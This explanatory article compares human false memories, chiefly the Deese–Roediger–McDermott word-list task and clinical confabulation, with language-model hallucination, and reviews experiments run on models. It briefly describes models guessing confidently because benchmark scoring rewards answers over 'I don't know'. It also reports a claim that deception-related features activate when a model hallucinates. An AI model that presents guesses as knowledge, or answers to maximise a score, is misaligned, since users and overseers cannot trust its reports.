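# Limits of the comparison between human false memory and language model hallucination

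## What human false memories and model hallucinations are

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened quite differently. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, makes an error that looks much the same from outside when it answers a factual question with a fluent, specific statement that is untrue. AI researchers call this a hallucination. The word comes from the study of perception, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that the error has little in common with what a hallucinating person experiences. People often compare it to false memory, which seems a better fit because misremembering also produces statements that are plausible and wrong.

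Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly enough to include errors such as miscounting the letters of a word given in the question. The comparison with human memory concerns only false statements that a model produces from what it learned in training, without a document or search result to draw on.

### The DRM task

Frederic Bartlett, who usually gets the credit for the first experiments on false memory, had people read a folktale and retell it repeatedly. He published the results in 1932, and later researchers mostly followed him in using stories, pictures or film. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, showed that lists of words, which had seemed too simple to mislead anyone, can also produce false memories. They took up a neglected experiment from 1959, in which James Deese had given people lists of twelve words. Each list consisted of common associates of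 one further word, which he left out. The list for "needle", for instance, included thread, pin, eye and sewing. People regularly recalled the missing word after some lists but never after others, such as the list for "butterfly". The difference depended on how often the words on a list bring the missing word to mind when people say the first thing they think of, a measure that correlated with false recall at .87.

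Psychologists now call the procedure the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, and the missing word the critical lure. For example, one list includes "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired", "blanket" and "snore", and its critical lure is "sleep".

For the first experiment, Roediger read six of Deese's most effective lists aloud to 36 students, at one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, under instructions not to guess. They wrote the lure for 40% of the lists and any other wrong words for only 14%, so they were not guessing at random. The lure appeared much more often in the last fifth of the words a student wrote than in the first fifth. In a recognition test afterwards, the students rated as heard 2% of unrelated new words, 21% of new words weakly related to a list, and 84% of the lures.

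In the second experiment, a new group of thirty students heard sixteen lists of fifteen words each on tape. They wrote down the words they could remember after half of the lists and did arithmetic after the other half. The recognition test also contained words from eight lists that the students had never heard.

| Roediger and McDermott's tests | List words | Critical lures |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, recall | 65% | 40% |
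| Experiment 1, recognition after recall | 86% | 84% |
| Experiment 2, recall | 62% | 55% |
| Experiment 2, recognition after recall | 79% | 81% |
| Experiment 2, recognition after arithmetic | 65% | 72% |
| Experiment 2, recognition, list never heard | 11% | 16% |

The last row rules out the explanation that people accept a word like "sleep" regardless of what they heard before. More than one laboratory has found the effect. In *How gist and association affect false memory*, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) tested 55 lists on 530 students, with no recall test beforehand. The students accepted 60% of the lures and 66% of the words they had heard.

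The students in this task misremembered an event. They all knew the word "sleep" and what it means, but many were sure they had heard it on a particular list on a particular day, when they had not. Psychologists call memory for particular experienced events episodic memory. General knowledge, such as the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, belongs to semantic memory, and people can have it without remembering learning it. Roediger and McDermott used a related distinction from Endel Tulving when they asked the students whether they remembered hearing a word or merely knew that it had been on the list. They expected the students to answer "know" for the lures, but the students answered "remember" more often than not.

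### Why people recall the missing word

One account of these errors is the activation/monitoring framework. As Chang and colleagues describe it, every word is a node in a network, and two nodes lie close together if people who hear one word often answer with the other. Hearing "bed" activates its node, and activation spreads to the neighbours, most strongly to the nearest. Nearly all the words on the list are neighbours of "sleep", so that node is activated repeatedly although nobody has said the word. On the test, the person has to judge whether "sleep" came from the list or from their own associations. Psychologists call this check source monitoring, and a false memory results when it fails. The spreading seems to need no effort or intention. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review, cites experiments in which people produced lures with their attention divided, or after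 a task that did not ask them to memorise anything. Explicit warnings reduce the errors, which fits the idea that people can do the check more or less carefully.

Fuzzy-trace theory instead proposes that people store two traces of a list in parallel. The verbatim trace holds the exact words and surface details, such as the voice that spoke them, and the gist trace holds their meaning. Retrieving a verbatim trace recovers the studied word, which helps the person reject the lure, "sleep". Retrieving gist supports any word that fits the theme, and no word fits it better than the lure. The theory also holds that verbatim traces fade faster, so memory for the studied words should decline faster than memory for the lure. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* describes this prediction. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True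 Memories?* reports three experiments with five- and eight-year-olds in which, consistent with the theory, false memories lasted better than true ones under some conditions.

The accounts are hard to separate because words that call each other to mind usually share meaning as well. Chang and colleagues tried to separate them by asking 150 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how closely the words in each list were related in meaning. They then compared these ratings with the strength of the associative links in one statistical analysis. The ratings better predicted which lures people would falsely recognise, while the links better predicted which they would falsely recall. Both factors appear to matter, and neither account has displaced the other.

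In the same study, Chang and colleagues checked the students' ratings against word2vec, a program that represents each word by numbers computed from its use in large bodies of text. The average similarity word2vec assigned to the words on a list correlated at .53 with the ratings. This is relevant to language models because it suggests that text alone carries at least some of the structure that leads people to falsely remember "sleep".

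### How a language model answers a factual question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does so with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights; DeepSeek-V3, one of the models that Kalai and colleagues questioned, has about 600 billion. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights step by step, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) writes the outcome roughly as

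θ ≈ arg min Σ L(x; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over all the texts x in the training data. The loss L(x; θ) is larger the less probability the model gave to the tokens that x really contains, and pretraining looks for the weights that make the total as small as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A sentence about someone's birthplace counts as any other sentence does: it shifts the weights a little towards making that sentence more probable.

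Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. To make it respond as an assistant would, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on judgements of its own replies. This post-training changes the weights again, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations. Afterwards, conversations with users do not alter the weights, and developers of a standard model must update them again to change its stored knowledge.

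A language model answers a question one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three assistants, without web search, for the title of his dissertation and got three different wrong titles that all sounded like dissertations in his field.

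Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination statistically. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model has little basis for giving a birthday that its training text mentions once or never. They prove that a model which fits its training data well will still make errors on facts of this kind, even when the data contain no errors, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Post-training could in principle teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I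 don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Weights and the context window

A language model's answer can draw on two sources, and many experiments on models concern only one of them. The first is parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines as the knowledge a model acquires in training and holds in its weights. The second is the context window, which is the text the model can read while it answers, including the question, the conversation so far and any documents or search results supplied.

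*Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes how a model turns the text in its context window into temporary numerical states, which it can use to answer later questions without updating its weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, treats these states as short-term memory that lasts for a session but not necessarily into the next one. For example, a model that is given an author's birthplace can repeat it ten lines later, but it loses the information in a new conversation unless the software has saved it as text and puts it back into the window.

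The two stores can also conflict. Augenstein reports that models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. In her group's tests, altered text changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, which is nearly the opposite of what a user would want. A finding about one store therefore does not automatically apply to the other. A model can reread a "sleep" list pasted into its prompt while it answers, because the words stay in the context window, but it cannot look up a birthplace in its pretraining text that way.

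### The two errors side by side

In the DRM task, a student hears a list of related words, including bed, rest and tired, and then writes down "sleep", which was not on the list. A language model with no access to search is asked where an obscure novelist was born. The novelist, invented here for illustration, was born in Leeds, wrote in the 1930s and set both of her books in Cornwall. Little record of her survives beyond catalogue entries and one short obituary. The model answers that she was born in Truro, in Cornwall.

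The two errors are fairly closely alike. Related material produces both of them. The list words activate "sleep", and the words that surround the author's name in the training text, especially "Cornwall", raise the probability of a Cornish town. Both errors are fluent, and nothing marks them as false. The student writes "sleep" in the same handwriting as "bed", and the sentence about Truro has the same form as a correct sentence about Leeds would have.

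Long before chatbots existed, Roediger and McDermott considered several explanations of false memory, including James McClelland's model of memory as a network of many simple, densely connected units. If words associated with "sleep" produce the same pattern of activity in such a network as "sleep" itself would, that pattern does not show whether anyone said the word. A language model is also a network of simple connected units, though a far larger one. Roediger and McDermott concluded that "all remembering is constructive in nature". Taken at full strength, the comparison implies that a language model's answers are constructed too, and that the same process produces the true and false ones.

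There are four proposed differences between human false memory and model hallucination. A false memory distorts or adds to a particular encoding episode, the event in which the person took the information in, whereas a model learns through many small adjustments and has no such event to distort. People's memories carry some information about where they came from, while a model's weights supposedly keep no record of source. Recalling a memory may make it changeable before the brain stores it again, a proposed process called reconsolidation, but answering a question doesn't change a model's weights. Finally, a person's confidence reflects something about the experience of remembering, while a model's confidence may measure something else, whether it is taken from token probabilities or from the certainty the model expresses in words.

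## Arguments for and against calling hallucinations false memories

The dispute over what to call these errors is partly about how strong the comparison with memory should be. In its weakest version, people and models only behave alike. For example, a model might wrongly answer "Truro" when asked where a novelist was born, and a person who once skimmed her obituary might make the same mistake. Researchers could support this version by asking people and models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Fluency alone is weak evidence, because nearly everything a language model produces is fluent. The DRM task offers a stricter test. Some of its word lists regularly lead people to remember the critical lure, a related word that was not on the list, while others rarely do, and researchers could check whether a model makes errors on the same lists.

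In a stronger version of the argument, both errors have the same functional cause, meaning that the same condition produces them even if their mechanisms differ. For example, a strong association might supply an answer when a more specific record is missing. To support this, researchers have to change the condition and see whether the errors change with it. They could train copies of a model on texts that mention Cornwall more or less often near the novelist's name and count how often each copy answers "Truro".

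In the strongest version of the comparison, hallucinations and false memories have the same mechanism, so the steps inside a model correspond to those inside a person. Behaviour can't show this, because different processes can lead to the same answer. Showing this would require measurements of a model's internal activations, experiments that alter them, and an equally detailed account of the human process. Psychologists don't have such an account yet, and the activation/monitoring framework and fuzzy-trace theory are still competing explanations of a single laboratory task.

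### The case for "confabulation"

Many writers who reject "hallucination" prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false statements that a patient makes without meaning to deceive. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who spent the weekend in hospital but claims she was at a friend's house.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for replacing the term "hallucination" with "confabulation". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. People who confabulate reconstruct something wrongly, influenced by what they know and expect, and don't recognise the mistake. Smith and colleagues think that models similarly reconstruct from patterns and context, and fail to recognise that the result is wrong.

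Some writers favour the word "confabulation" partly because it doesn't imply consciousness. Yet they define it as the production of a false memory, and patients who confabulate typically believe what they say. Unlike "hallucination", the word doesn't imply that a model perceives, but it still suggests that the model remembers and believes.

Smith and colleagues also compare a language model to the left half of the brain, and a human reviewer to a missing right half. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right half, which they argue leaves a literal-minded and overconfident left half in charge. The analogy is a reasonable way to explain why a hospital should have someone check a model's output, but the anatomy is more complicated than the analogy suggests. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports confabulation after damage to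 more than twenty areas, towards the front and the back of the brain.

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) place the similarity mainly in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". Both people and models fill gaps and keep the result coherent, and leading questions can mislead both. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast two cars were going when they smashed into each other, and a model is more likely to give a false answer when the prompt asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism.

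They also usefully exclude cases where the model repeats an error in its training data, which they treat as misinformation rather than confabulation. The same distinction applies to people. Someone who repeats a claim they read in a faulty catalogue, that the novelist came from Truro, is remembering the catalogue correctly.

Elsewhere in the article, de Boer and colleagues come close to proposing that false memories and hallucinations share a functional cause. They describe brains and models as systems that draw inferences under uncertainty and make errors when expectation outweighs evidence. They report no experiment that tests this description, which is broad enough to also cover a weather forecaster who relies too heavily on the seasonal average.

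Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, define confabulation as an impulse to tell stories, in which people who lack the details for a coherent account invent plausible ones. The researchers propose that models do the same. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or not stories. They then used it to score how much the replies in three collections of dialogues resembled stories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

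| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had higher story scores in all three collections. The gap is about half a standard deviation in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth in HaluEval, the one collection in which a language model wrote every hallucinated reply. The FaithDial replies can't serve as examples of human false memory, because their writers were making conversation and there is no sign that they were misremembering anything. Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher story scores were more coherent, but the relation was tiny, with a pseudo R² of 0.004 where 1 would be a perfect fit. These results modestly support a likeness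 in behaviour, but they don't test the proposed impulse.

### Confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, calls the parallel between hallucination and Korsakoff's syndrome formal, not metaphorical. Patients with the syndrome, which results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), can't form new memories of events, and some make up plausible accounts of what they have been doing and believe them. Borrill thinks that the patient and the model share a process that runs forward without checking back. A model can't withdraw a token once it has added it to its answer, and a patient accepts a made-up memory without comparing it with what happened, so in both cases somebody else has to catch the error.

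Borrill supports his claim of a formal equivalence with a table of five likenesses. A formal equivalence would need a defined mapping between the steps of the two processes and a proof that the mapping preserves how one step depends on another, but the table provides neither. One row pairs the patient's belief in the memory with the model's fluent and confident output, which compares a person's state of mind with a property of a text. Borrill also finds the same pattern in email and file synchronisation, where a deleted message can return because one device had a stale copy. If the pattern covers that too, it explains little about what patients and language models in particular have in common.

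The forward-only process isn't unique to faulty memory either. Like a model, a speaker can't take back a word, but both can correct themselves in the next sentence. Borrill answers that even a model's written reasoning comes out one step at a time, but this is also true of a healthy person thinking aloud.

The comparison with clinical confabulation has its own problems. Borrill gives hippocampal damage as the root cause of confabulation, whereas *A neurophenomenological model* places the classic damage in the mammillary bodies and part of the thalamus. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also describes a scheme that separates four forms of confabulation: stray errors in memory tests, plausible but often false remarks prompted by conversation ("momentary" confabulations), fantastic stories with no basis in reality, and a "behaviourally spontaneous" syndrome in which disoriented patients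 act on their false ideas. The answer "Truro" looks most like a momentary confabulation.

The case for calling hallucinations confabulations relies heavily on the idea that both fill gaps. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a review, concludes that a desire to fill gaps seems to explain some momentary confabulations, but researchers found no link between that desire and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Patients with the spontaneous kind also performed no differently on tests of executive function, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, from equally forgetful patients who did not confabulate. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes another account, in which many confabulations are true memories displaced in time. A patient who puts a real visit in the wrong year makes a different kind of mistake from a model that names a Cornish town as a birthplace it never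 learned. It is therefore plausible that some momentary confabulations share a functional cause with hallucinations, but doubtful that other confabulations do.

### Whether any word borrowed from the mind helps

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all the current metaphors. On their theory, a metaphor works when understanding a familiar domain helps us understand another. It fails if the domains are too dissimilar, if it is unclear which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or if the familiar domain is poorly understood. They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because researchers define it differently, it requires conscious experience, and it occurs in perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action.

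"Confabulation" is at least as unclear, and *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that specialists have not agreed on its causes or definition. Pantsar and Fabry consider a narrower sense that avoids this problem, in which a person has an apparent memory of an event that is unrelated to anything in their past. They object that a chatbot has no personal past to seem to remember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do the same.

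A third candidate is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Michael Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024, including a "soft" form that requires no intention to mislead. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda. The "hard" form does require an intention to mislead, and they point out that users can describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions even if it has none.

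The objection that people and chatbots are different kinds of system isn't enough on its own. Pantsar and Fabry themselves give the mind as a machine as an example of a metaphor that works, since it lets people call themselves rusty although minds don't rust. They could answer that having lived through something is what matters in remembering. That is a good answer if the comparison is with episodic memory, but it doesn't apply to comparing "Truro" with an error of general knowledge. Their complaint about unclear definitions also applies poorly to DRM errors, which they don't discuss, because the experimenter in that task knows exactly which words were on the list.

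Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call the errors "inaccurate" or "wrong", and they ask what a metaphor adds. The best reply would be to show that the metaphor leads to correct predictions. If a model gets the novelist's birthplace wrong, the word "wrong" applies equally to Truro, Aberdeen and Tokyo, whereas memory research suggests that the error should be close to whatever the training text associates with her. If such predictions fail, Pantsar and Fabry are right, and the metaphor adds only the danger they warn of, that users will take it literally and think a chatbot has beliefs.

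The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that their errors outwardly resemble human ones but denies that the resemblance means much. His *Humans versus Machines* lists reasons why people say untrue things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Models have no intentions or emotional states. Both their errors and their true statements come from reconstructing which words are likely in a context.

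This rules out lying and drugs, but the list also includes misremembering, and Marcus gives no separate argument about it. He stresses that a single process produces both true and false statements, but Roediger and McDermott concluded something similar about human memory. He may still be right that the mechanisms differ, but this feature doesn't show it. His claim that models never check facts is also too broad, since some current assistants search for sources before answering. It is more plausible when a model answers from its weights alone.

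Marcus's practical point is sound, however. A model's mistakes still need correcting even if people make similar ones. Knowing that a colleague might also have said Truro doesn't help a librarian who needs the novelist's real birthplace.

### Guessing and misremembering

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks hallucinations are guesses, not false memories. He compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin. Guessing "Thomas Edison" has perhaps a one in ten chance of being right for any question about an inventor, while leaving the answer blank has none. Few students would make up a whole essay and its citations, because they would be ashamed. A model has no shame, and it is trained to predict text whether or not it has grounds for the prediction. Alexander therefore thinks we need to explain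 why models sometimes avoid guessing, which he attributes to the training companies give them after pretraining.

He overstates one step. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but pretraining does. A model that spreads its probability over many birthplaces does better overall in pretraining than one that puts it all on Truro, so pretraining rewards well-judged uncertainty about the next token.

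The larger difficulty is that guessing and misremembering differ in what the person is aware of. A student who writes "Edison" knows that he is guessing, whereas students who accepted a DRM lure mostly said they remembered hearing it. So the guessing view needs evidence that a model detects when it has no basis for its answer. Alexander believes it does, and reports that researchers see deception-related features activate in a model when it hallucinates.

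Evidence that a model's internal states differ between true and hallucinated answers would be relevant if it held up, but it would not settle whether hallucinations should be called false memories. In the readers' discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader mentions two brain-imaging studies in which true and false recollections produced different neural responses even when people endorsed both equally. Such a difference can exist without the person knowing that a memory is false, and the same might apply to a model. Another reader notes that human memory also has to trade false alarms against misses. Even honest remembering therefore involves deciding how much evidence is enough. In a word-list test, someone who accepts every word that feels familiar will recognise more of the words that were on the list, but will also accept more of the lures, which were not.

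In *Knowledge and memory*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) describes asking the assistant Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby. Claude named three methods, one after another, that did not exist. Sloan admits that he would have typed exactly the same names if forced to guess, but he did not guess, because he checked his memory and found no record of learning them. He argues that people remember learning, which gives each piece of knowledge "some tag, some tether" that a guess lacks. He likens a model's weights to DNA, an inheritance that nobody remembers acquiring. He expects hallucination to remain a huge problem until a new kind of model lives in the world.

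False memories are a difficult case for Sloan's argument because people feel the tether even when it is missing. But the argument only requires the tether to work most of the time, and it does. Even in the DRM task, people rarely accept a new word that is unrelated to the lists.

People may not need to remember learning something to avoid guessing about it. They often know general facts without remembering how they learned them, and some people with amnesia pick up new facts without being able to recall learning any of them. Sloan himself can't connect every Ruby method to a time and place. If a bare sense of knowing or not knowing is enough to prevent a guess, developers might be able to train something equivalent into a model without giving it life experiences to remember.

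Sloan's admission about the method names is more interesting than his prediction because it suggests that people and models may produce the same wrong candidates for similar reasons but differ in what happens to a candidate afterwards. The activation/monitoring framework makes the same distinction, between association and source monitoring, and the comparison could work well for association but poorly for source monitoring.

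### The mismatch between the two tasks

All these arguments leave out a difference between the questions put to people and to models. In the DRM task, participants judge whether "sleep" was on a particular list, which they can't settle from general knowledge. The right answer to a question about a birthplace doesn't depend on how anyone learned it. A person can answer it correctly without remembering the source, or wrongly without any false recollection. The equivalent of the DRM question for a model's parametric knowledge would be whether a certain sentence appeared in its training text. A model that answers "Truro" when asked for a birthplace makes no claim about what that text contained.

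The fairer human counterpart may therefore be an error of general knowledge, such as saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia. People make this error because Sydney is more famous than Canberra and comes to mind more easily, not because they misremember an event. This comparison avoids Pantsar and Fabry's objection about personal experience, but it leaves out the vivid sense of remembering that makes false memories striking.

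De Boer and colleagues give an example of a general-knowledge error that both people and models make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Many people who make this error know the story but fail to notice the wrong name. The example is a good match for a model that knows a fact and is misled by the question, but a poor match for one that never learned the fact.

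A direct comparison would ask people and models obscure factual questions under the same rules about guessing. Results from students told not to guess are not directly comparable with those from a model whose training favours an answer over "I don't know". The DRM task can still be a fair test of a model if the word list is in the context window, because there is then a definite fact about which words the model has just received.

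## Memory experiments run inside the context window

Researchers have given language models several of the tasks psychologists use to study human memory, including the DRM task. In nearly all of these experiments, the words or facts the model has to remember are in the context window, either in the same prompt as the question or earlier in the conversation. The reported rates of false memory range from zero to roughly the human level. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers tested and how they scored it.

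### Critical lures in a list the model can read

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, closely followed Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models eight lists of fifteen words and then a recognition test of 48 words, each of which it had to label "old" or "new". Half of the test words came from the eight lists. The other half were the critical lures of those eight lists, the lures of four lists that the model had not seen, and twelve ordinary words from those four unseen lists. In one condition the model took the test immediately, and in the other it first solved simple arithmetic problems.

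The model labeled all the studied words as old in both conditions. It also labeled 11.4% of the critical lures as old, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues first described these results as "highly consistent with the DRM effect observed in humans", and the revised version of their paper still lists the DRM effect among the human-like patterns.

The excess for lures is 6.1 percentage points, and it depends on only eight words. One lure out of eight is 12.5%, so the 11.4% rate must be an average over several runs, but Cao and colleagues don't say how many. That is about 0.9 lures per run, compared with the 0.4 expected from the error rate on other unstudied words, so the whole effect is about half a word per run. More runs would make the average more precise but would still test only the same eight lures. A single lure that the model accepted in about nine runs out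 of ten could produce the entire 11.4%.

The baseline is also imperfect, because people accept lures slightly more often than other words even when they never heard the list. The best comparison would be with the four lures from unseen lists, but Cao and colleagues give no separate rate for those.

The GPT-4 result is therefore "consistent with the DRM effect" only in direction. The students in Roediger and McDermott's equivalent experiment accepted 72% to 81% of the lures, at least as often as they accepted words they had heard, whereas the GPT-4 model nearly always distinguished the lures from words on the list.

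Cao and colleagues also tested two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights). Both recognised every studied word and rejected every lure. Cao and colleagues interpret this as poor generalisation, because they use acceptance of lures to measure both false memory and generalisation from a word's associates. That seems wrong, because a model that correctly rejects "sleep" may still have identified sleep as the theme of the list.

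de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a larger version with six open models. They put all the word lists into the first message, eighteen of them according to the appendix, and then asked about one word at a time over 168 further messages. They repeated this with thirty variations in the wording and layout of the prompt.

| Model | Studied words recognised | Errors on critical lures | Errors on unrelated new words |
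|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

The three larger models accepted almost none of the lures. De Langis and colleagues say that people accept 70% of the lures from these lists, but their appendix gives human accuracy on the lures as 63%, which would mean that people accept only 37%. Both figures come from the same earlier experiment, so at least one must be wrong, but even 37% is far above the larger models' error rates.

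Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest lure effect of the six chat models. It wrongly accepted a fifth of the lures and none of the unrelated words. Qwen2 7B wrongly accepted more lures, but it accepted just as many unrelated words, so it had a general bias toward answering that a word had been on a list. Without the unrelated words as a control, its results would have looked the most human of the six.

The two studies produced conflicting results on model size. In the experiments by de Langis and colleagues, smaller models were more susceptible, whereas Cao and colleagues found the effect only in the much more capable GPT-4 model. Two closely related Llama models of the same size accepted no lures in one study and 6.8% in the other. Prompt wording may explain these differences. De Langis and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can reverse which of two models does better, even when they differ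 by ten percentage points or more. A six-point difference between lures and other words, measured with a single prompt, could easily have the same cause.

### A human-like rate from word embeddings

The closest match to human false memory comes from a system that doesn't answer questions at all. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long row of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. Search software uses such models to find passages related to a query. Theirs, called BGE-large, produces 1,024 numbers for each text, which can be treated as a direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The similarity of two texts a and b is then the cosine of the angle between them:

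cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two texts that point in the same direction score 1, and the score falls as the directions diverge.

Ray Barman and colleagues converted all 24 published DRM lists and their lures into embeddings. They modeled remembering with a simple rule that counted a word as old if it was similar enough to the studied words. They tried similarity thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, at which the rule accepted no unrelated words but accepted 14 of the 24 lures, or 58.3%. They compare this with a human rate of about 55%.

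They stress that they didn't tune anything to obtain the match, and they did choose the threshold on other grounds. But the rate depends on the threshold, and they acknowledge that theirs is a convention. People do accept some unrelated words, 11% in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, and a threshold loose enough to allow that would let through at least as many lures. The human figure is also questionable. It matches the students' recall rate in that experiment, but deciding between old and new is a recognition test, on which the students accepted more of the lures. With only 24 lists, the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 39% to 76%, so the near-perfect agreement is partly luck.

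The rule accepted lures more often than unrelated words over a wide range of thresholds. This finding is more robust, and it fits Chang and colleagues' word2vec result.

Ray Barman and colleagues conclude that biological and artificial memories "fail for the same reason". Their experiment can't show this for chat models, because it didn't put a list in a context window or have a model generate an answer. They note that they applied an embedding model designed for sentences to single words, and that other embedding models might give different rates. They declare financial interests in a company called Dynamis Labs.

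The 58% from embeddings and the near-zero rates from large chat models are consistent. In the terms of fuzzy-trace theory, the embedding rule uses only gist. It treats any word above the similarity threshold as if it had been on the list, without checking the list itself. A chat model with the list in its context window has a perfect verbatim record and can look for the exact word. People have the gist and a fading record of the words, which would explain why they make more of these errors than the chat model does.

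Embedding-based systems and chat models also differ in how they classify words as old or new. Ray Barman and colleagues set the embedding threshold themselves, while a chat model's tendency to answer "old" depends on its training and the prompt. Qwen2 7B's errors on unrelated words show how much that tendency can vary.

The embedding result is more relevant to assistants that store notes outside the context window and fetch them by similarity. Such an assistant could fetch a note about one novelist in response to a question about another with a similar life. Ray Barman and colleagues expect such errors in similarity search generally, though they allow that explicitly checking the source could reduce them.

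### Confusion among overlapping facts

The DRM task tests whether associations learned long before the experiment interfere with memory for a list. Facts within the studied material can also interfere with each other. Suppose someone learns that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church and the doctor is in the park. They will find it harder to recognize these facts than a fact about a person and a place that each appear only once. Psychologists call the number of studied facts that include an item the item's fan, and they call the extra difficulty the fan effect.

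Cao and colleagues gave a language model sentences that each paired a person with a place, then asked it about true pairings and about false ones that recombined the same people and places. With 32 facts, its accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared once and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

They also report the result as d′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates a person's ability to tell old from new from a general readiness to say yes:

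d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of old items called old, and the false-alarm rate is the share of new items called old. d′ is the difference between the two rates after each is converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so someone who says "old" equally often to old and new items has a d′ of 0. The model's d′ fell from about 4.1 at fan 1 to 3.1 at fan 2. In a 1977 experiment in which people had ample time to answer, it fell from 3.92 to 2.45.

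In their revised version, Cao and colleagues extended the range to a fan of 20. They replaced people and places with made-up identifiers, so that the model could have no earlier associations with them, and used 980 facts in each of five runs. As fan rose from 1 to 20, the share of false pairings the model accepted (false alarms) rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while the share of true pairings it recognised (hits) stayed between 97.0% and 98.8%.

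Human results partly agree. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, and hits did not decline consistently. In the 1977 experiment, false alarms rose from 3% to 7% between fan 1 and fan 2, but hits also fell, from 98% to 90%. Only the direction of change is comparable, since neither human experiment went beyond fan 4.

The pattern is also relevant to theories of memory. In ACT-R, a well-known computer model of human thought, an item's activation spreads more thinly when more facts share it, which should weaken recognition of the true facts. In global-matching theories, people compare a test item with everything they studied and add up the matches, so a false pairing becomes more familiar as its parts occur in more facts, even though they never studied the pair. The language model behaved as global matching predicts. Cao and colleagues don't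 infer that it has the same mechanism, and rightly point out that incompatible theories can predict the same behaviour.

This is better evidence for a shared functional cause than any of the DRM results, because Cao and colleagues varied one condition over a wide range and the errors changed with it. However, the model's ability to separate true from false pairings didn't fall at every step, although it was lower at fan 20 than at its best. False alarms also increased during the test as the conversation grew longer, so length contributed to the errors too.

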